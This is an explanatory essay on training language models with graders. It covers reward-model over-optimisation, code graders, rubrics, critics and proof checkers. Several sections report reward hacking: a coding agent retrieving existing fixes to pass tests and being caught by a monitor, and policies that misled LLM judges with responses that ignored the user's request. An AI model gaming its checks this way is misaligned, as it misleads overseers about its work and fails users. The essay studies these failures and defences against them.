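Su and colleagues also compared the two approaches, scoring 23.1 with fine-tuning on examples and 31.2 with their best run trained using a grader. If the examples were the dataset's short reference answers, the fine-tuned model had no reasoning steps to copy, so the comparison is weak evidence about imitating a strong model's full solutions. Rule-based grading scored 24.2 with the same algorithm as the best run, so most of the advantage over fine-tuning depended on having a better grader.

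Some methods fall between grading and imitation. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), the policy writes its own answers, but the reward is higher when a second model assigns them a higher probability, which pulls the policy towards answers that the second model would write. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a grader learns to tell reference answers from the policy's, and the policy gets a higher reward when its answer looks like a reference. The grader trains alongside the policy, but the method sometimes skips the grader's updates so that it doesn't become too strong too quickly. If the grader could always spot the policy's answers, they would all score near zero, and the policy would have little to learn from.

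Many developers train a model by imitation first and by grading its attempts afterwards. StepFun trained its model on cleaned-up records of successful research, then added reinforcement learning on the grounds that a model can't learn from trial and error by copying alone. Imitation comes first because grading works only once the model sometimes succeeds.

### What a stronger grader can't supply

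If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time. The policy learns nothing from the other groups, even with a perfect pass/fail grader. In the formula for picking between two outputs, c(1 − c) is close to zero, so raising q barely helps. In the Fortran experiment, the policy began improving from a similarly low success rate, but the experiment used more attempts per problem and thousands of problems, some presumably much easier than others. A grader that gives partial credit can also rank failed attempts if it judges them accurately enough.

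Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave models several of their own solutions and asked for one combined answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was right 65.7% of the time with a single solution and 75.2% after combining. At least one of the original solutions was right on 81.7% of problems, and accuracy never exceeded that level, even when the combining was repeated. The team concludes that the model couldn't build a correct solution from wrong ones.

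Training can move this limit. The same team tried a reward that encourages varied attempts by crediting the policy when at least one of several succeeds. On HMMT 2025, the share of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved at least once in four attempts was 5.2% before training, 15.9% after ordinary training and 22.1% after training with the new reward. The other contests showed smaller gains or none.

The policy also inherits the grader's preferences and blind spots. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with graders that give verdicts without reasoning first. The policies' scores from those graders kept rising while their scores from a more trusted judge started to fall. Distillation can also pass mistakes to the policy. In RLLM, GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers used to train the grader, and it had also written the answer key for some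 of the problems. An error it makes consistently could spread from the key to the labels, then to the grader, and finally to the policy. In contest mathematics, scores on problems with official answers would probably expose a serious error, but many other subjects have no such check.

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to grade it. The model could grade itself, which improved both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B by about four points. DeepSeek-V4 also grades its own outputs on tasks that are hard to check. Alternatively, the developer could train the model as a grader on problems with known answers, where labelling requires only a comparison, and then have it grade answers to problems without known answers. RLLM's grader was trained this way, but on answers from a much weaker model. Qwen3-1.7B, the only model in the study that was trained to judge its own answers, hardly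 improved as a judge, and the team didn't try this with Qwen3-32B.

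## What happens when the model outgrows its grader?

Developers usually measure a grader's accuracy on outputs from the untrained policy. Training then changes those outputs, so the grader can become less accurate even though the grader itself is the same. Suppose the grader is a set of tests, and 40% of the policy's programs are correct, 55% are wrong in ways the tests catch, and 5% are wrong in ways the tests miss. The tests pass 5 of every 60 wrong programs, a false-acceptance rate of about 8%. If training removes every program the tests catch and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, 89% of the policy's programs will be correct, but the tests will pass all the wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 100%.

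Correctness more than doubled in this run, but every program now gets the same grade, so the policy can't learn anything more from the tests. The learning signal fades well before that point. When 95% of outputs pass, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no failure (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and those groups give GRPO no signal. In a real run, incorrect programs that pass the tests can also replace correct ones, lowering correctness while the reward stays high.

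### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a fall in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", in place of human labellers. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy's outputs against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, peaked and fell. They call optimising past this peak over-optimisation.

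They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one the proxy likes most, the formula is

gold score = d × (α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it is

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

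Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped once the proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. They show that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would still rise whenever the proxy's score did, only more slowly.

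The team compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but the result suggests that "outgrowing" a grader is partly misleading, because a grader can fail when training moves the policy too far from the outputs the grader learned from, even if the policy is no more capable than the grader.

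Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far the grader's data allows a policy to move. In their simplified model, the improvement over the starting policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt, and σ is how much the responses vary in true quality. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The best of N random draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations, so examining many more responses raises the best one only slightly.

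While K is the smaller term, letting the policy move further raises the limit. Once K is no longer the smaller term, only more data raises the limit, and the gains are slow. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises it by 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this kind of formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

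The proof assumes developers choose the comparisons without knowing which responses are good. Collecting new comparisons on the outputs of a partly trained policy breaks that assumption, so the limit may not apply to a grader that developers keep retraining. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the proxy k times at equal distances would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assumed α and β would be the same each time and didn't test the prediction.

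Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences. They also cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation.

### Are better programs harder to grade?

A more capable policy's mistakes may be harder to detect, even if the policy never learns to exploit the grader. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested this with graders that read programs without running them. Each grader was given a competitive programming problem and two to five solutions, and had to pick the only correct one. The solutions used in training came from models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong ones passed at most half of the tests.

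The team then tested the graders on new problems under four conditions, one for each column below. The first column uses solutions like those in training. The second uses solutions from larger models in the same families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, but the wrong solutions are as bad as those in the first. The "near misses" column uses solutions from the smaller models again, but the wrong ones pass 70% to 90% of the tests. For the last column, the team added misleading features to the solutions, such as false claims about whether the code works. The figures are percentages of correct choices, and guessing would score about 32%.

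| Size of grader | Like training | From larger models | Near misses | Misleading features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | 49.6 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| 7B | 74.8 | 67.3 | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| 14B | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 83.7 |

The 14B grader lost about four points when the solutions came from larger models and 21 points when the wrong solutions were nearly right. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that code graders handle more capable generators well. This holds in their test, but the test removes much of what makes a capable policy hard to grade. As a policy improves, more of its wrong programs will be near misses, so the third column is probably a better guide to the later stages of training.

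A better grader delays the problem. The 14B grader in the table could write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning during training. A version limited to 4,096 tokens scored 65.0 on solutions from larger models and 54.6 on near misses.

The near misses came from only 137 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The "larger models" are also much less capable than current ones. Nobody trained a policy against these graders, so the wrong programs hadn't been selected to fool them.

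### Watching how the agent got its answer

In *The Verification Horizon*, a policy learned to exploit its grader, a set of ordinary test suites. The Qwen Team trained a coding agent, Qwen-Turbo, to fix problems in real software projects and rewarded it for passing tests. The tests examine the agent's final code but not how the agent produced it. An agent can therefore earn the reward by finding an existing fix instead of working one out, or by interfering with the check.

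The team had already blocked the obvious shortcuts, for example by removing later changes from each project's history. In a review of attempts on the training tasks, the agent still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of cases, and 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

The team therefore added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network use, against a list of suspicious patterns. The agent received a penalty for any match. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

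The table compares the policies trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. A "clean" success passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a "shortcut" success passes the tests but triggers it. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, monitor | Shortcut, no monitor | Shortcut, monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 |
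| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and shortcut successes, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the policy trained without the monitor. In that run, the pass rate could keep rising while shortcuts made up a growing share of successes, and the clean success rate fell sharply late in training. The same tests became a worse guide to the policy's ability as training went on.

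The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the same monitor that penalised the policy in training also determined which successes counted as clean in the evaluation. A shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise would count as a clean success. The monitor could also flag an attempt that would have passed without a shortcut, in which case 40.22% understates the ability of the policy trained without the monitor. People could check a sample of the clean successes, or the team could rerun both policies in an environment that blocks the known shortcuts.

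The experiment compares an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed. Training another policy with the original list of patterns would measure their effect. The monitor also may not have needed to be more capable than the tests at judging code, since its main advantage was that it had access to how the agent had worked.

### When the second grader is fooled too

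The monitor used information that the tests lacked. A safeguard that takes fewer resources is to have a second model grade the policy's outputs and check whether it agrees with the first grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues, shows how this can fail.

The team treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The team then used the graders to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and used the gold judge to score the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

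The middle column below shows how closely each grader agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, corrected for chance, where 100 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how the gold judge scored the policies at the end of training.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---:|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
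| 4B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, learned to reason without copying it | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, learned to reason without copying it | 86.0 | Low |

All these policies eventually got high scores from the graders that trained them. Among graders that didn't reason, larger ones delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak, but neither a larger grader nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. Agreement with the gold judge didn't predict the hacking, since the 14B grader without reasoning agreed with that judge slightly more often than the 4B reasoning grader did.

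The policies in the two "High" rows were less successful than their scores suggest. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning grader. Every response used the same strategy to mislead the grader into giving a high score, and none did what the user had asked. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies found effective strategies around then. Some of the earlier improvement may have been real.

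The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to the baseline's about 90% of the time. That score placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and close to o3, although it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning grader that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by misleading the judge. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach this level, so the result depends on the policy as well as the grader.

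The most likely reason the deception carried over from the training grader to the gold judge is that a grader that learns another model's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so a policy that misleads the student will probably mislead the teacher too. Consistent with this, policies also exploited the graders that learned to reason without the gold judge's example, but those policies didn't fool the gold judge. Copied reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and the graders hadn't learned from its reasoning. Different language models therefore seem to share some weaknesses.

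The paper describes access to the gold judge's reasoning as essential to a grader's effectiveness. The results support that if effectiveness means high scores from the gold judge. But the examples the team read suggest that the copied reasoning helped policies mislead the gold judge.

A second grader is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two graders each pass 10% of bad outputs, 1% of bad outputs pass both when their mistakes are independent, and 10% do when their mistakes are the same. Training makes shared mistakes a bigger problem because it favours the bad outputs that the first grader passes. Even a much more capable second grader may not help, since an 8-billion-parameter policy misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

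This is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about experiments that use a model for the final evaluation. For instance, GPT-4.1 scored the policies in the comparison of five graders on medical questions. Those policies may not have learned to mislead it, but reading a sample of their responses would be better evidence than a score from another model. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend against relying on a single model judge or benchmark.

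Gao and colleagues had excluded this kind of behaviour from their conclusions. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader, and warned that the trends they had measured might break down once models could. The Llama policy needn't have intended to deceive. It generated many responses, and training reinforced the ones that scored well.

### Do the grader and the policy have to improve together?

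*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy becomes more capable, so the grader has to improve alongside it. The paper assumes that every grader checks a stand-in for what people want. People can't state everything they want in advance, and often notice an omission only when a result exposes it. Training then pushes the policy towards outputs that satisfy the stand-in, including ones people would reject. Reward hacking is therefore inevitable if training continues long enough, and a grader can only postpone it.

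The experiments support the narrower claim that several particular graders stopped working as training continued. These included the tests in the monitoring experiment and every grader without reasoning that Liu and colleagues tried. In the Qwen Team's work on web pages, policies trained with graders that were given code and screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A grader that operated the page in a browser gave better results, and code length stayed stable.

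None of these results shows that every fixed grader must fail. In the earlier experiment with naturally faulty test suites, false acceptances didn't become more common. The web-page result fits the view that graders need to improve, but it could equally mean that the team should have started with a grader that used the page. A direct test would compare a grader that developers keep updating with the best fixed grader they could build with the same resources.

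The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem as independent support, but the theorem limits a changing grader as much as a fixed one, so it gives no reason to expect that updates to the grader will keep up with the policy.

Tasks with an exact check are the clearest cases in which a model does not outgrow its grader. For example, a bug-free program that checks factorisations is as accurate for a policy that can factorise 40-digit numbers as for one that struggles with four digits. Once the policy solves every problem in the training set, all its outputs get the same reward and it stops learning. The developer then needs larger numbers but can keep the same grader. The same holds for logical formulas and formal proofs.

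The Qwen Team could reply that even an exact check is only a stand-in for what someone wants. If a hospital asks for a staff rota that meets a list of conditions, but the list doesn't say that nobody should work two nights in a row, a program can check every listed condition perfectly and still pass a useless rota. This reply is right, but the hospital needs a better list, since a more capable checker of the same list would pass the same rota. If "reward function" includes the choice of task and conditions, the thesis covers nearly everything people use models for, but it no longer implies that the grader has to become more capable whenever the policy does.

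The thesis is more convincing for tasks that depend on judgement, such as writing reports or large programs. There is reason to expect any learned grader to have a limited useful range, because of over-optimisation, and to expect that range to shrink as the policy improves, because of near misses. How soon a grader needs replacing would then depend on how far training moves the policy, so a short run may finish before any problem appears.

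Updating the grader helps only if the update adds something the old grader lacked. The Qwen Team compares the process to adversarial training, in which a generator learns to produce realistic samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator is trained on samples correctly labeled as real or generated, but a grader for open-ended work has no such supply of correct labels, and its own past verdicts can't provide them. In the monitoring experiment, new patterns came from a model that reviewed the policy's attempts. If that model misses the same shortcuts as the monitor, the list of patterns can grow after every round and still not cover them.

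## What can make up for a less capable grader?

A developer who can't get a more capable grader can sometimes give the existing one an easier job. Someone can write down in advance what a good output contains, a computer can run the output and record what happens, or the policy can supply a proof that a simple program can check. Each of these relieves the grader of only part of the judgement, so it helps only if that part was causing the mistakes.

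### Writing the criteria down

Rubrics differ in how much judgment they leave to the grader. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a single overall score, separate scores for several qualities, and lists of yes-or-no criteria. With a yes-or-no list, the grader decides whether a response does something, not how well.

A rubric criterion can contain knowledge that the grader would otherwise need. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood, and the policy has to say how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. With a rubric, the grader doesn't have to know this and only has to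 check whether the response recommends about 150.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows how the policy's score depended on the information the grader was given.

| Material given to the grader | Policy's score (%) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (rates the response from 1 to 10) | 23.9 |
| A reference answer (rates the response from 1 to 10) | 31.7 |
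| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the grader a reference answer raised the score by nearly eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another four. A model that imitated the expert answers scored only 20.4%, so the answers were far more useful for grading than for imitation. Rubrics written by doctors did no better than those written by a model, even though the test itself uses doctors' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the paper's main evaluations, so some of the gains may reflect that model's quirks.

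Rubrics helped the weakest grader most. In a separate experiment, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. For the 14B and 32B graders from the same family, rubrics added only 0.1 and 0.8 points. Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics made the results more consistent across graders, but the gap between the policies trained with the best and worst of the four graders shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9.

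They also asked graders of different sizes to choose between an answer that doctors had approved and a version that another model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics improved the choices at every size, and small graders again gained the most. This test may overstate the benefit of rubrics, because the rubrics were probably written using the approved answer as a reference. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less but still beat plain ratings.

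A good reference answer also mattered more than a capable model for writing the grading criteria. Without reference answers, policies trained with rubrics from six models, ranging from a 7B Qwen model to GPT-4o, scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. When one of the six, o3-mini, had the reference answers, the score of the policy trained with its rubrics rose from 32.4% to 35.9%, a gain slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six.

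The criteria also have to be specific. Training with a fixed list of four general criteria produced a worse policy than training with rubrics written for each question. One of the general criteria was that the response contains correct information. A grader needs as much medical knowledge to judge that for a medical answer as it would need with no rubric.

Badly worded criteria can mislead a grader. In the bicarbonate rubric, an item about a common mistake, "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection, describes a bad answer, but the corresponding item in a chemistry rubric describes a good one, which must not make a certain assumption. Both items have a weight of −1, so a grader that applied them literally would penalise good chemistry answers. Making both weights positive would reward bad medical answers. Dropping all the items about common mistakes left the policy's score unchanged at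 37.2%. Adding up fixed weights also worked less well overall than letting the grader read the whole rubric and choose a score from 1 to 10, perhaps because the grader could then interpret badly worded items sensibly.

### Running the output

Even with an excellent rubric, a grader may still be unable to tell what code will do by reading it. The Qwen Team had this problem with its first grader for web pages, which was given the source code, some screenshots and a checklist of about 26 items per page. The grader's ranking of eight models over 671 tasks was close to the human ranking (the correlation was 0.81 or 0.905, depending on the grading model). But on individual pairs of pages, the grader agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain part of this gap, but errors on single pages can also cancel out when averaged over hundreds of tasks. They don't cancel out in the same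 way in reinforcement learning, which uses the individual verdicts.

Screenshots also can't establish whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address. As already described, policies learned to raise their scores from graders of this kind by writing longer code. The replacement in *The Verification Horizon* operates the page in three stages:

1. A model reads a description of the page's elements and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key.
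2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
3. A second model scores the recording against the checklist, with the source code alongside.

Planning every action in advance takes less compute than choosing each one after seeing the result of the last, and an early mistake can't influence later choices. But the plan can't adapt, so if the first click opens an unexpected window, the remaining actions may test nothing useful.

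The team used this grader to pick the best of four attempts at each task, then trained an intermediate version of Qwen 3.7 Plus on the chosen attempts. The model's score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose by 36 points. The human scores are better evidence, because repeating parts of the evaluation moved the benchmark rating by up to 30 points. Neither result shows how much the grader contributed, since training on randomly chosen attempts might also have helped. The reinforcement learning runs are more informative because they compared graders directly. In those runs, the grader that used the browser led to higher test scores.

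The grader still has to decide what to try. When the team gave the checklist to the model that planned the actions, the ratings of both models it tested rose by about 15 points, presumably because the actions then reached more of the features that counted toward the rating. Someone also has to judge the recording, and a browser can't help judge whether a page looks good.

### Looking for one fault

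If one error is enough to reject an output, a grader can look for the most likely error and pass it to a more reliable checker, instead of assessing the whole output. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the critic, to do this. The critic reads the policy's output and names one suspected error, which an external check confirms or rejects. The critic earns a reward if the error is real, and the policy earns one if it isn't.

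One of their tasks was writing short biographies. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, and the usual method looks up every one. The critic instead picks a sentence and states the false claim in at most eight words. The check first confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, so that the critic can't earn rewards by inventing errors, and then compares the claim with Wikipedia.

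| Training method (Qwen3-8B) | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct | Look-ups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic names one error | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic matched exhaustive checking while using less than a fifth of the look-ups. Its lead in accuracy is small, and the test covered only 50 people, but with a smaller policy it also led on average over three runs (0.831 against 0.793).

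A critic can be wrong quite often without doing much harm, provided that the check is sound. If it flags a correct output, the check clears the output and only a look-up is wasted. Missed faults are more serious. Suppose the critic finds a real fault in a flawed output 40% of the time. The other 60% of flawed outputs receive the full reward, so the false-acceptance rate is 0.6, while every correct output still passes. With four independent suggestions per output, the rate would fall to 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Suggestions from the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

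The check can't be unreliable in the same way. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly below its starting point (0.607 against 0.619). The critic therefore reduces how much checking is necessary, but the checking still has to be accurate.

They also tried a frozen critic, which did not learn during training. The share of correct claims was about the same as with a trained critic (0.825 against 0.817), but the policy made fewer claims, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The final scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, differed by only two problems (92.1% and 93.3%).

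For programs, the critic proposes an input on which the code should fail. It doesn't have to work out the right output, because the check runs a reference solution on the same input and compares the results. Training this way raised one model's average score across several coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on ordinary tests, with about eleven times as many problems, gave 52.3. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reference solutions, which were then filtered with existing tests. If a reference solution contains the same bug as the policy's code, no input the critic proposes can reveal it. When the task is to translate a program, the original can serve as the reference, which avoids most of this problem.

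### Letting the policy write its own tests

In *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a program, then writes tests for it, sees the test results, and revises the program, all without a separate critic. Training allowed three rounds of this.

A policy that grades itself could give itself rewards it hasn't earned, so the training checks its tests against known correct solutions. A test is valid, and runs on the policy's program, only if the correct solution passes it. The policy earns one reward for the share of its tests that are valid and another when the next version of its program passes more of the dataset's own tests. The part of the output that contains the program gets no credit for valid tests, because otherwise the policy could write worthless code with good tests and still earn a high reward.

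The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88% during training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the policy solved 34.8% with its first program and 38.7% after 25 rounds. A policy trained the ordinary way, with one attempt per problem, solved 32.8%. Revision corrected 7.5% of the wrong programs and broke none of the right ones.

Jin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the better tests, but their comparisons suggest that simply running code accounted for much of the improvement. With the same procedure and no special training, the starting model's score rose from 28.4% to 31.8% in eight rounds. When the starting model wrote the programs and the trained policy wrote the tests, the score reached 33.8%, so learning to write tests added about two percentage points here.

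A valid test can also be useless. An input of zero may be easy to get right in both the program and the test, but it counts as much towards validity as an input that exposes an overflow. The reward for improving the next program offsets this to some extent. The tests also don't measure efficiency unless a program runs out of time, so a slow program that finishes within the time limit can earn full marks.

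The known solutions are available only during training. Afterwards the policy relies on its own understanding of the task, and a misreading can cause errors in both the program and its tests, as it did for the coding agents that stopped once their own tests passed. When the task is to translate a program, the policy could keep comparing its tests with the original program after training.

### Proof checkers

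A formal proof can rule out faults, which even well-chosen tests can't do, and checking one takes little skill. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check, mostly with a program called HOL Light, whose trusted core is a few hundred lines long. The project finished verifying the proof in 2014.

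Formal proof checking is the clearest counterexample to the idea that complex outputs need capable graders. The writer of a formal proof has to supply every step, and the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that is a thousand times longer takes more computing time to check, but it doesn't need a more capable checker. The writer can be a person, a language model or a random process, because the checker doesn't rely on the writer's competence.

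The difficulty moves to the policy, which has to find the proof. A correct program without a proof gets no reward, so the false-rejection rate can be very high at first, and a policy that never completes a proof has nothing to learn from. The developer also has to close a few loopholes. Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, lets writers add their own assumptions, and it gives only a warning when they leave a placeholder where a proof should be. The grader must reject proofs that use either to avoid proving the result, but a simple program can check for this.

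No proof checker can judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose the policy has to write a function that sorts a list, and the statement requires only that the numbers in the result are in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is easy. The statement should also have required the result to contain the same numbers as the input. Someone who understands sorting has to notice the omission, but reading one statement usually takes much less work than reading a long proof.

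The same division of labour applies to research mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can leave the argument to the checker but must still read the formal definitions and theorem to check that they match the claim in the manuscript. The checker also can't establish whether a result is new or interesting.

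Formal proof has also worked on translated programs. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) studied seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 9,500 lines of C. They proved, almost automatically, that the machine code an ordinary compiler produced from it behaves as the C code allows. They didn't have to trust the compiler, because the proof covered its output. They left out hand-written assembly routines and the operations that control the hardware. The old version of Bun is about 56 times as long as seL4, and a compiler's output usually follows its source more closely than a language model's translation does.

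*VERT* (2024) uses a related method for translations into Rust by language models. It first converts the original program mechanically, which gives a faithful but hard-to-read version. A language model then writes a readable version, and automatic tools compare the two. One of these tools covers all inputs, but only up to a fixed number of repetitions of each loop, so its guarantee is weaker than a full proof. Most of the programs were short.

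A proof that a translated program is correct can use the old program to define the correct behaviour, except where the two are meant to differ. The new Bun fixes some of the old version's bugs, so it would have been impossible to prove that the two matched. Someone would have had to list the intended differences first.

### Learning to grade from easier problems

When a task has no formal statement and no reference program, a developer may still have reliable labels for easier versions of the task. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a grader on solutions to problems from the three easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and then used it to grade solutions to the two harder levels. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with such a grader scored 34.0% on a 500-problem test. A 34-billion-parameter model reached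 52.5% when the grader helped choose among 1,024 answers to each problem. Current models score far higher, but the experiment established that a grader can be useful on problems harder than any in its training data.

Hard competition problems often combine steps that also appear in easy ones, which probably helped. A grader that can recognise a mistake in algebra can do so in a long solution as well as a short one. The skill is less likely to carry over if the harder problems produce new kinds of mistake. For instance, the code graders that Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained on badly wrong programs were much less accurate on nearly correct ones.

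Before relying on such a grader, a developer can measure this loss on a few held-out hard problems. Someone has to label those problems correctly, but this is much less work than labelling enough to train on.

### Applying them to a code translation

The table sets out how each substitute would help with a port like Bun's.

| Substitute | What the grader no longer has to work out | What still needs judgement |
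|---|---|---|
| A rubric | What a good translation requires | Whether the list is complete, and whether the code meets each item |
| Running both programs | What the code does on a given input | Which inputs to try, and which differences are improvements |
| A critic that names one fault | Whether every part of the code is right | Where a fault is likely, since a missed one earns the full reward |
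| A proof checker | Whether the proof is valid for every input the statement covers | Whether the statement covers what users need, including the operating system and the bugs to fix |
| A grader trained on small translations | How to recognise kinds of fault that also occur in small programs | Faults that arise only when many parts of a large program interact |

One substitute can also make up for the limits of another. In Bun's port, a modest critic that read the comment about the placeholder block size could have suggested a test project with too many long filenames for the table, and running the old and new versions on it would have exposed the fault. The assertions that disappeared from release builds are harder to spot, but once an engineer has found one, "no debug-only assertion contains a call that does real work" can go into the rubric, and a much less capable grader can look for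 the rest.
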